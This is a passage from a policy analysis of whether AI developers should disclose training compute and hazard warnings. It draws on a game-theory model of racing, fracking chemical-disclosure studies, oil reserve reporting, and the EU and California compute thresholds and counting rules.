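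*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' unsafe choices in a laboratory game depended on whether they were ahead or behind and on what their rivals had done earlier. Their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict those choices once the researchers accounted for both factors. These analyses were exploratory, and the participants did not have a company's budget or managers.

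### A safety warning that reveals progress

In Ding's own model, a laboratory finds a dangerous capability in its AI. If the laboratory warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But a rival also reads the warning and, since advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. This can happen even though the warning contains no technical instructions or test scores.

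In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced. The rival gains 10 from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Speeding up costs 3, and a confirmed hazard adds another 3 because hurrying becomes more dangerous. If P is the chance that the laboratory is advanced, the rival's expected gain is

10 × P − 6

The rival therefore benefits from speeding up only if P is above 60 percent. If every laboratory that found a hazard had to publish it, P would be 70 percent and the rival would always speed up.

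When warnings are voluntary, laboratories can stay silent. A laboratory gains 4 from a public warning, partly because it makes an accident less likely, and loses between 0 and 12 preparing it. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other loses 1, so advanced laboratories have more reason to keep quiet. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that P, the share of warnings that come from them, would fall to 44 percent, and the rival would no longer gain by speeding up. If the rival never sped up, P would be 70 percent and it would gain by doing so. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. P is then exactly 60 percent, and the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

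Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders, which the rival cannot see. It reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4.

| | Public warnings only | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60% | 60% |
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18% | 31% |
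| Other laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 28% | 33% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | −0.159 |

An advanced laboratory now gains only 0.25 by going public, and loses 3 if the rival speeds up. It will therefore go public only if the chance of the rival speeding up is at most 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 8 percent. If the rival sped up more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up in response. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, which is enough to keep P at 60 percent.

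The rival draws the same conclusion from a public warning as before but acts on it much less often. The total number of public warnings rises slightly because laboratories have less to fear from publishing.

The effect is this large only if the confidential channel is nearly as useful as a public warning. If a confidential report were worth 3, the rival would speed up after a third of public warnings. At a value below about 2.2, no laboratory would use the channel, and the rate would return to 61 percent. The result also requires that confidential reports never leak to the rival. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the drop from 61 to 8 percent is not a forecast for any real policy.

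Paying laboratories to publish can backfire in the same example. If a subsidy raises the value of a public warning from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) similarly find that when firms compete to be the first to invest in a risky project, policies promoting disclosure by all firms may do harm, especially if competition is severe.

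### From a hazard warning to a compute figure

Compute figures, like hazard warnings, reach rivals as well as the people they are meant to help, and the developers with the most to lose from disclosure have the strongest reason to withhold them. The Transparency Index's results on compute fit this pattern.

However, rivals do not learn from a compute figure that hurrying is dangerous. Without the extra penalty of 3 for a confirmed hazard, the rival in Ding's example would speed up whenever P was above 30 percent. It would then react to every public disclosure, even though advanced laboratories would still withhold more often. Adding the confidential channel would again bring the rate down to 8 percent, but about four-fifths of the advanced laboratories that reported would do so confidentially.

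A rival can also read the developer's investment directly from a compute figure, distinguishing 10²⁷ FLOP from 10²⁴, instead of guessing it from the developer's decision to publish. If a very large figure were certain to make the rival speed up, every advanced laboratory in the example would choose the confidential channel, and the public would see figures only from the other laboratories. Ding's balance between silence and pursuit would then no longer apply.

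A developer can spend a great deal on a disappointing model, so a rival that can test the finished model has better evidence of how far behind it is than one that knows only what the developer spent. News of a large training run is most likely to influence a rival before the model comes out, or when the model does surprisingly well for its size.

The benefits of disclosure also differ. Thousands of software maintainers may need to hear about a vulnerability, but a regulator can read a compute figure without anyone else seeing it. A confidential report may therefore be nearly as useful to the regulator as publication, which is the condition Ding's result requires. Outside researchers would get nothing from a confidential report, however.

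### Anthropic's warning and OpenAI's response

Ding's main real-world example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic limited access to the model and started Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft would use it to help secure important software. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

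Rivals had evidence of Anthropic's progress besides the warning. Anthropic published summaries of the model's test results, and on the same day AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised the model as "a fundamentally new model class". The episode therefore cannot show how rivals react to a warning alone.

One week later, on April 14, OpenAI expanded a program that gives security specialists access to its models for cyber defense. OpenAI had started the program on February 5, two months before Anthropic's announcement, though the timing of the expansion suggests a response. Even if it was a response, giving defenders more access is different from developing a stronger model faster. OpenAI was paying attention to Anthropic, since Sam Altman called its presentation "fear-based marketing" on a podcast published on April 21, but Ding finds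 no public record that OpenAI changed its release schedule.

Showing that a company sped up requires knowing what it had planned before the news. Ding recommends comparing the company's later actions with its existing schedules for computing and releases. Outsiders rarely see these schedules, so they can usually show only that the company acted after the news.

### OpenAI's mathematical effort

In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says it heard rumors on September 1, 2026 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a \$1 million prize. OpenAI says it was "inspired by these rumors" and by a large improvement in an internal model to set its AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

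The agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first one started. Verifying the proof by computer took another 17 hours. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on September 8 OpenAI announced the result, which it produced with a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

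OpenAI named the rumors as a reason, so this is a documented reaction to news of a rival's progress. We cannot tell from it how much sooner OpenAI acted because of the rumors, since OpenAI also mentioned its improved model and might have tried these problems soon anyway.

The rumors may also have given OpenAI technical help. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that word of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that OpenAI denies its researchers or agents saw the work before it became public. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI learned something about how to solve the problem, in addition to hearing that someone had apparently solved it.

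OpenAI could react within days because it already had a suitable model and enough chips to run it. A rival that wanted to match a much larger training run would first need chips, buildings and electricity, which can take months or years to arrange. It might still move staff or bring forward an experiment right away.

### Why companies advertise their size

Companies that don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model often publicize how much computing capacity they plan to build. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend \$500 billion on American data centers over four years. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta would spend \$60–65 billion on capital investments that year.

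Meta had already told investors in October 2024 to expect much higher spending in 2025, and companies take far longer than three days to plan budgets of this size. Although the order of events makes this look like a race, there is no evidence that Stargate changed the number Zuckerberg announced. It may have influenced when he announced it.

Companies have commercial reasons to make such announcements. Investors want to know that a developer can afford to compete, and OpenAI told its own investors that it had more computing capacity than Anthropic. Customers want to know that a supplier can meet their demand. Researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments. When Zuckerberg announced a one-gigawatt cluster called Prometheus in July 2025, he also promised Meta's new AI laboratory more compute per researcher than any competitor had.

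Announcing a large cluster might also discourage smaller companies from entering the market. But the firms in Kocourek's model can prove their breakthroughs, whereas a cluster announcement is only a plan, which the company can delay or scale back. Like Khrushchev's boast, an exaggerated plan could provoke rivals to build more without giving the company that announced it any lead. Satellite images help rivals judge how much of the plan the company has carried out.

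Public announcements of gigawatt-scale clusters weaken the argument that companies should withhold compute figures because publishing them might provoke a race. A company that announces such a cluster has already given its rivals a reason to build more. Publishing the compute figure for a finished model would also show how much of that capacity the company used on one training run. That could still influence how large a rival makes its next model, but it is a smaller concern than the announcement of the whole cluster.

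## Forced disclosure and copying: fracking in Pennsylvania

AI companies have mostly chosen what to publish, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a disclosure from the company's reasons for making it. American gas drillers had less choice, because starting in 2010, one state after another required them to report the chemicals they pumped into the ground. The drillers objected, as AI companies do now, that rivals would learn their trade secrets. Researchers could check whether this happened in Pennsylvania, and a larger study has measured what the public gained from such rules.

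Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, releases gas from shale by forcing millions of gallons of water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock. The chemicals make up 2 to 3 percent of the fluid and cost little compared with the rest of the job, but they can greatly affect how much gas comes out. Drillers were still testing new mixes when the disclosure rules arrived. Many wells were close to homes, and residents feared that toxic chemicals would get into their water.

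### From paper files to a public website

Pennsylvania introduced its rule in two stages. From February 2011, drillers had to report each well's chemicals to the state regulator, but rivals could hardly access the reports, as Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning by Viewing?*. Visitors had to book an appointment three or four weeks ahead and could see about 25 documents a day. At some offices, about a fifth of the requested documents were missing. A subscription database held scanned copies, but these often appeared at least 18 months late. In April 2012, the state moved the reports to FracFocus, a public website. Drillers could already look up how much gas each well produced, so they could now see both a rival's chemical mix and how well it had worked.

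Fetter and colleagues obtained reports from the first stage, partly through public-records requests, and research assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing them up. Combined with the FracFocus data, these reports gave the chemicals, location and output of 4,862 wells. For each well, the team worked out which earlier mixes the driller could have seen. Even after April 2012, half the reports took more than 49 days to appear online, so at any moment drillers could see some recent mixes but not others. The study mainly compares these visible and hidden mixes. This is not a true experiment, because drillers had some control over when they uploaded a report and may have held back their best mixes for longer.

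### How much the recipes converged

The team compared every pair of wells, 11.8 million in all, using a measure called the Jaccard index:

similarity = (A × B) ÷ (A + B − A × B)

A is the share of the first well's chemicals, by concentration, that the second well also used. B is the share of the second well's chemicals that the first also used. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the similarity is 0.44. Similarity ranges from 0 for wells with no chemicals in common to 1 for wells with the same list of ingredients, even if the proportions differ.

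Two wells from different drillers scored about 0.2 lower for similarity than two wells from the same driller. When the later driller could have seen the earlier mix, the gap shrank by only 0.009 to 0.013, or about 5 to 7 percent. Fetter and colleagues take this as a sign of copying, but the change is uncertain. Each well appears in thousands of pairs, and their standard errors for this result do not account for that. Among pairs of wells whose fracturing contractors they could identify, visible mixes were about 0.01 *less* similar to the later driller's mix than hidden ones.

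Contractors had a much larger effect. When two drillers hired the same contractor, their mixes were about 0.10 more similar. Like AI researchers who change employers, contractors seem to have carried recipes between companies without anyone publishing them.

### What copying was worth

Copying other drillers at random would not help much, so the team also examined whether drillers gained by resembling the right wells. They estimated each company's productivity after allowing for region, gas prices and the amount of fluid. They then gave each well two scores for how closely it resembled other companies' recent wells, with more weight on the wells of productive companies. One score covered the mixes the driller could have seen, and the other covered mixes that were still hidden. In simplified form, their result is

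log(gas per foot) = 0.076 × log(1 + visible score) − 0.018 × log(1 + hidden score) + other factors

The effect of the hidden score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the whole industry had been moving towards better chemicals, wells whose mixes resembled productive companies' hidden mixes should also have done better. They did not, so copying is the more likely explanation.

By these estimates, a well at the 75th percentile of the visible score produced about 29 percent more gas per foot in its first six months than an otherwise identical well at the 25th. The same difference in the amount of fluid raised output by 16 percent. The 29 percent compares wells and does not measure how much the law raised average output. That gain was probably much smaller, since visibility barely changed how similar drillers' mixes were overall. Better data on how much gas the rock held also lowered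 the estimate behind the 29 percent from 0.076 to 0.046, which would reduce the difference to about 17 percent.

Large companies benefited too. The estimate for drillers with at least 50 wells was slightly higher, at 0.091. By contrast, GPT-3's published settings seem to have helped small teams more than large ones.

A recipe also had to suit the local rock. Pennsylvania's northeastern shale is harder and yields dry gas, while the southwestern shale is softer and also yields liquids. In their February 2021 draft, Fetter and colleagues found that the productivity of visible wells affected copying only if those wells were in the copier's region. EleutherAI likewise had to adapt GPT-3's settings to its smaller model.

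### Fewer experiments

Disclosure may also have discouraged drillers from trying new mixes. The team compared each mix with those of the previous 1,000 wells and called it experimental if it did not fit into any cluster of similar mixes. The share of experimental wells fell from 6.6 percent before April 2012 to 3.8 percent afterwards. Among the most productive quarter of drillers, it fell by about two-thirds, while rivals copied these drillers' experiments more often:

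| Drillers, by productivity | Experimental wells before | Experimental wells after | Rivals' wells copying them, before | Rivals' wells copying them, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 10.3% (11 wells) | 3.5% (27 wells) | 0.06% | 0.64% |
| Second quarter | 2.0% (6 wells) | 3.0% (41 wells) | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Third quarter | 4.9% (12 wells) | 1.5% (12 wells) | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Bottom quarter | 7.4% (9 wells) | 1.0% (2 wells) | 0% | 0% |

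A driller that expects rivals to copy its discoveries has less reason to invest in finding them. Fetter and colleagues compare forced disclosure to shortening a patent. In separate work, Steck estimates that the prospect of learning from others can substantially reduce investment while a technology is very uncertain, but has a negligible effect later.

The evidence on experiments is thinner than the evidence on output. The "before" period covers only seven months and 38 experimental wells, 11 of them from the top quarter. The breakdown by productivity also implies that the overall rate of experimentation fell from about 5 to 3 percent, a similar drop to the one the team reports, from 6.6 to 3.8 percent, but at lower levels. The rate may have fallen simply because drillers had found mixes that worked.

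The numbers have also changed between drafts. In 2019, the research organization NBER summarized the first version in *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation*, which gives a fall from 15 to 5.7 percent for the top drillers. NBER circulates the study as a working paper and lists only a 2017 conference version as published.

### Ingredients that stayed secret

Drillers could apply to withhold the names of ingredients they considered trade secrets, so rivals in Pennsylvania could not copy everything. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, studied states that require drillers to justify such claims and found that wells with secret ingredients produced more on average. After a federal law strengthened trade-secret protection in 2016, the share of wells with a secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points in states where protection had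 been weaker. If drillers kept their best ingredients secret, a rule without exemptions would have led to more copying than Fetter and colleagues observed.

Some drillers seem to have used the exemption to hide what they put into the ground rather than to protect inventions. In *Comply or Explain*, Jiang (2024) found that companies that were not innovative, and so had few inventions to protect, kept more chemicals secret where nobody was monitoring nearby.

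### What happened to the water

In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) examined 16 states whose disclosure rules took effect between August 2010 and March 2015. They collected 325,351 measurements from rivers, lakes and streams over 14 years and looked at four salts that are highly concentrated in fracking wastewater. Within each state or river basin, they compared areas with and without fracking, before and after the state's rule took effect. Because the states acted at different times, a nationwide improvement in drilling technology is unlikely to explain the results.

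After the rules took effect, salt concentrations in areas with fracking fell by 9 to 14 percent relative to areas without it. The fall was significant for chloride, barium and strontium, but not for bromide. Salt levels usually jump three to six months after drilling starts, when a well brings up large amounts of wastewater. This jump was 22 percent smaller under the rules. Spills and leaks also became less common in the four states with spill data. Bonetti and colleagues found no such improvement around conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.

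In an earlier draft, Bonetti and colleagues estimated that drilling slowed only slightly, with the rate of new wells falling by about 5 percent. In their later draft, they attribute more than 90 percent of the improvement to cleaner operation and the rest to less drilling, and they find no significant change in how much oil and gas the new wells produced.

Bonetti and colleagues argue that the rules worked through public pressure. Local news coverage, protests and the number of volunteers at anti-fracking groups all rose after the rules took effect. Water quality improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in states that gave drillers less time to file. It improved further as FracFocus became easier to use. These results suggest that publishing the reports works better than giving them only to a regulator, though the study did not compare the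 two directly. Fetter and colleagues think a competent regulator could have achieved many of the benefits without publishing the reports.

The chemical mixes that rivals copied had little to do with the cleaner water. Fracking pollutes rivers mainly through spills and careless handling of wastewater, and the water improved about as much whether drillers had changed their chemicals a lot or a little. States might have gained much of the benefit by publishing each well's location, date and operator while keeping the exact mix from rivals. Nobody has tested this, and it might have worked less well because the names of toxic chemicals helped alarm the public.

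### Which AI disclosures resemble a chemical list

A rival can act on a chemical list more easily than on a training compute figure. A driller about to fracture a well could change the chemicals at little extra cost and see within months whether the new mix worked. The Pennsylvania sample includes more than a thousand wells a year from 2011 to 2014, so drillers had many chances to try a rival's recipe. A compute figure gives an AI developer no recipe to try, and a single attempt at matching 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about \$35 million in chip rental.

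The closest AI equivalent of a chemical list is a published recipe. GPT-3's data mixture resembles a list of ingredients with their concentrations, and the model's test scores showed how well it had worked. DeepSeek's description of V3's architecture was just as usable, and Moonshot built on it. A developer can test many such details on small models before paying for a large one. The Pennsylvania results therefore support Google's reluctance to disclose Gemini's architecture and data more than they support withholding a compute figure on its own.

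They also suggest that leaders forced to publish their recipes run fewer experiments, which a count of copied methods would miss. The drop could be larger in AI than in gas, because an AI company can lose customers when a rival catches up. A driller loses little when a rival's wells improve, since gas sells at the market price whoever produces it. Publishing a compute figure would not discourage experiments in the same way, because rivals still would not know which of the leader's experiments had succeeded.

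*Environmental Transparency and Value Appropriation from Innovation*, a study of more than 170,000 fracked wells across the United States, finds that drillers claimed fewer trade secrets in districts with more support for environmental regulation, especially if they had rock that suited their recipes. Competitors without such rock could not profit from the recipe, which is another reason why disclosure might do a leader little harm. Large stocks of chips might protect AI leaders in the same way, yet the developers thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it, perhaps because their closest rivals also have plenty of chips.

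### Oil and gas reserves

Reserve announcements are a closer parallel to disclosures of AI training scale, because both give a quantity without explaining a company's methods. Public oil and gas companies in North America must report their reserves, the amounts they have found and expect to extract. *Disclosure Regulation and Competitive Interactions* finds that when one company announced a larger increase in reserves, its competitors' shares did worse around the announcement and the competitors invested more. The study used two outside changes, stricter reporting rules and the arrival of fracking, to check that disclosure was the cause. Further tests indicate that the announcing companies lost some of their competitive edge.

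This is better evidence of pursuit than the AI episodes, because it covers many companies and measures their investment. It shows that competitors can respond to a number even if it contains nothing they can copy. But a reserve announcement reports a result, and compute is only an input, so the announcement is more like a compute figure plus a strong test score.

| Disclosure | What a rival learns | How the rival can judge the result | What acting on it takes |
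|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical list | ingredients and concentrations | the well's gas output | a small change to a planned well |
| AI recipe | architecture, settings, data mixture | test scores | small experiments, then a training run |
| Reserves | how much a company has found | the figure is itself a result | more exploration and drilling |
| Training compute | how much a company used on a model | test scores, once the model is out | chips and money for a similar run |

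Competitors may also respond more readily to reserves because a large find can show that a region or type of rock is worth exploring. GPT-3's size similarly showed AI companies that scaling was worth pursuing, but companies already convinced of that learn less from a new compute figure.

During the shale boom, oil and gas companies also volunteered forecasts of their capital spending. *Investment Opportunities, Market Feedback, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2026) finds that they issued more of these forecasts, and fewer earnings forecasts, than similar companies in other capital-intensive industries. Their investment also began to follow the stock market's reaction to these forecasts more closely, which suggests that managers used the reaction to judge their plans. The companies evidently thought this feedback was worth letting competitors see the forecasts too.

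## What regulators and outside researchers do with training figures

Regulators use training figures to decide which legal duties apply to a model and which models to test. Outside researchers use them to forecast progress, check companies' claims and estimate energy use. These uses need different figures, and some don't require the figures to be published. Only the decision about legal duties has an official margin of error, so the precision entries for the other uses are rough judgments.

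| Use | Figure needed | Precision needed | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model crosses a compute threshold | training compute under a fixed counting rule | within 30 percent in the EU | the developer and the regulator |
| Deciding who answers for a modified model | the original model's training compute | enough to compare it with the compute for the modification | companies that modify models |
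| Choosing models for closer testing | training compute, alongside test results | a factor of two or three | the regulator and its testers |
| Forecasting capabilities | training compute of many models over several years | a factor of two or three for each model | researchers |
| Checking a company's claims | chip-hours, active parameters and tokens | about a factor of two | researchers, journalists and the regulator |
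| Estimating energy use | chip-hours and type of chip | about a factor of two | researchers and energy planners |

### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and may pose "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, explains that the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Developers may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

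These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the law but left these rules on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

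California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model, and those with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

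Neither law requires developers to publish the compute figure. The public needs only a yes-or-no answer to know whether a law applies to a model.

The EU regulator needs more precise compute figures than outsiders can estimate from test scores. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers may estimate compute from their chips or from the model's architecture, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. At that accuracy, a reported figure below 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is safely under the threshold, and one above 1.4 × 10²⁵ is safely over it. Outsiders' estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ could mean anything from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵.

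The Commission also needs the figure early. Developers must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows it will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. A figure published at release, months later, would come too late to help the Commission prepare.

Companies that modify someone else's model can use its compute figure to work out whether they take on a developer's duties. Under the EU guidelines, they generally do if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, and the model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to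 train, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If nobody outside Meta could have known or estimated the training figure, the limit would have been 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a quarter as much. Secrecy about a very large model can therefore leave companies that modify it with duties they would otherwise avoid, though few use anywhere near this much compute.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

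A compute threshold is useful for choosing which models to test only if a manageable number of models exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it goes to training released models. They assumed that the largest model uses between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute, and divided the rest among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest account for about 90 percent of the compute.

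| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges, but this is a weak test because they had set the method's assumptions using data from the same years. They relied on a database of notable models, which probably makes their central estimates too low. On the other hand, EU law does not cover every model in the count, since some developers release models only outside the EU.

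The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the central forecast for the end of 2026, there would be about two models above the current threshold for each staff member. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But in Kumar and Manning's central forecast, 24 models exceed 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, roughly the number that exceeded 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, so the change would delay the growth in the regulator's workload by only about two years.

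A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a steady number of new models, about 15 a year. But developers would need to know the threshold. If the regulator announced a figure that was exactly one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the leader's compute. The regulator could avoid this by basing the threshold on public estimates or on the general trend in training compute.

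### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI argues, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, that compute was a better guide to a model's abilities when the EU drafted its law than it is now. Developers now improve models in several ways that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute can miss or understate.

Training figures can miss compute when a model is distilled, meaning it is trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance but took only 3 percent as much compute to train. A regulator that counted only the smaller model's training would miss nearly all the compute behind its abilities. Developers also use one model to write training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case. The EU counts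 compute spent on such synthetic data, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked by Trump, did not. Epoch AI finds that existing rules also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Another problem is that some operations add much more ability than others. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1, at its highest setting, scored 77 percent. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more training compute. Some of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question, which doesn't add to the training count. Tools for searching the web or running code can also make a finished model more capable without further training.

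A small model can therefore be nearly as capable as a much larger one and still fall below the threshold. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5, but its training probably took well under 10²⁵ FLOP. Google has an interest in this argument because its models are subject to the thresholds, but the evidence from Chinese models also supports it.

Epoch AI does not conclude that regulators should abandon compute. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. The alternatives are harder to use early on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, points out that test results become available only after a developer has built a model, and evidence of its effects on society only after release. The report recommends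 using compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter and never as the only test.

EU law already provides ways to correct some of the compute filter's mistakes. The Commission can consider a model's test results, size, energy use and number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. The Commission could therefore designate a model like Kimi K2.5, but it would have to identify the model by something other than its compute.

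### Rules for counting

The compute figure for a model also depends on what its developer counts. Suppose a developer trains a large teacher model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, distills it into a product with another 3 × 10²⁴, and discards two earlier versions of the product that took 2 × 10²⁴ each. The product alone is far below the EU threshold. Adding the teacher brings the total to 9 × 10²⁴, which is just below it, and adding the discarded versions brings it to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

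Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers will exploit choices about what to count once legal duties depend on them. They object to the Frontier Model Forum's advice to leave out discarded versions and repeated operations, and would count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data preparation and failed attempts.

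Casper and colleagues make two main exceptions to what developers would count. Developers could leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, so that the rules don't discourage it. They could also leave out freely available models and data from others. But a developer might then release a half-trained model, build on it and claim that the first half of its training was freely available, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so.

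They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, since a developer can shift spending from one to the other. For example, it can pay people to write text, which takes no compute, or generate text more cheaply with models, which takes a lot. Each developer would submit an itemized report explaining its estimates and exemptions.

Counting all compute makes evasion harder, but it also makes the total a worse measure of the finished model. A developer that wasted half its compute on failed experiments would appear to have built a model twice the size. Erben and colleagues propose counting only computation that directly contributed to the released model's parameters. This rule seems to leave out discarded versions, but it better fits the EU's aim of predicting capabilities.

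The EU has adopted part of what these critics want. Its guidelines count the larger model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that developers must also keep records of how they made their estimates. However, Erben and colleagues expect each new definition to encourage training methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

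To count compute more accurately, regulators also have to ask for more sensitive information. An itemized report would show how a developer divided its compute among data, failed experiments and post-training, which is more useful to a rival than the total. Regulators need this detail to check the total, but the public doesn't need most of it.

### Checking a company's figures

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute by two methods, one based on chips and the other on the model's size and training text, so that the regulator can compare them. DeepSeek published enough about V3 for anyone to make this comparison. The 6ND rule, which uses model size and the amount of training text, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a sixth of the chip's peak 8-bit speed,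 so the reported chip-hours are physically possible, even allowing for considerable inefficiency. A company could still pass this check by falsifying all its figures consistently.

The same figures give an estimate of energy use. An H800 draws up to 700 watts, so V3's chips used at most about 2 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Someone who knew only the FLOP figure and assumed the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would have calculated 0.8 gigawatt-hours. Chip-hours are therefore more useful than FLOP for estimating energy, and they reveal less about the model's design than its parameter and token counts do.

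Outsiders have rarely used a published figure to hold a company to account. The clearest case is Casper and colleagues' criticism of V3's reported cost of under \$6 million. They call the number misleading because it leaves out the cost of training a model from the R1 series that DeepSeek used to improve V3. R1's additional training cost only about 5 percent as much as V3's official run, so this omission was small if the earlier model's training cost a similar amount. The figure also excludes research and failed experiments, which probably made a bigger difference, but DeepSeek had disclosed that exclusion. The criticism is better evidence that people misread a narrow cost figure than that DeepSeek concealed a large expense.

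Published figures have done more to expose researchers' mistakes than to show companies breaking rules or promises. They revealed that Mertens and colleagues had overestimated V3's compute, and they helped Hoffmann and colleagues find that earlier models had been trained on too little text. Such corrections help science and may improve policy.

### What the public adds to the regulator

Bommasani and colleagues make two arguments for publication. The first is that a company loses little competitive advantage by publishing what its competitors already know. Competitors can often estimate a conventional model's compute to within a factor of two, so this argument supports publishing a figure of about that precision. It is weaker for reasoning models, whose compute outsiders can barely estimate, and it does not support publishing an exact breakdown.

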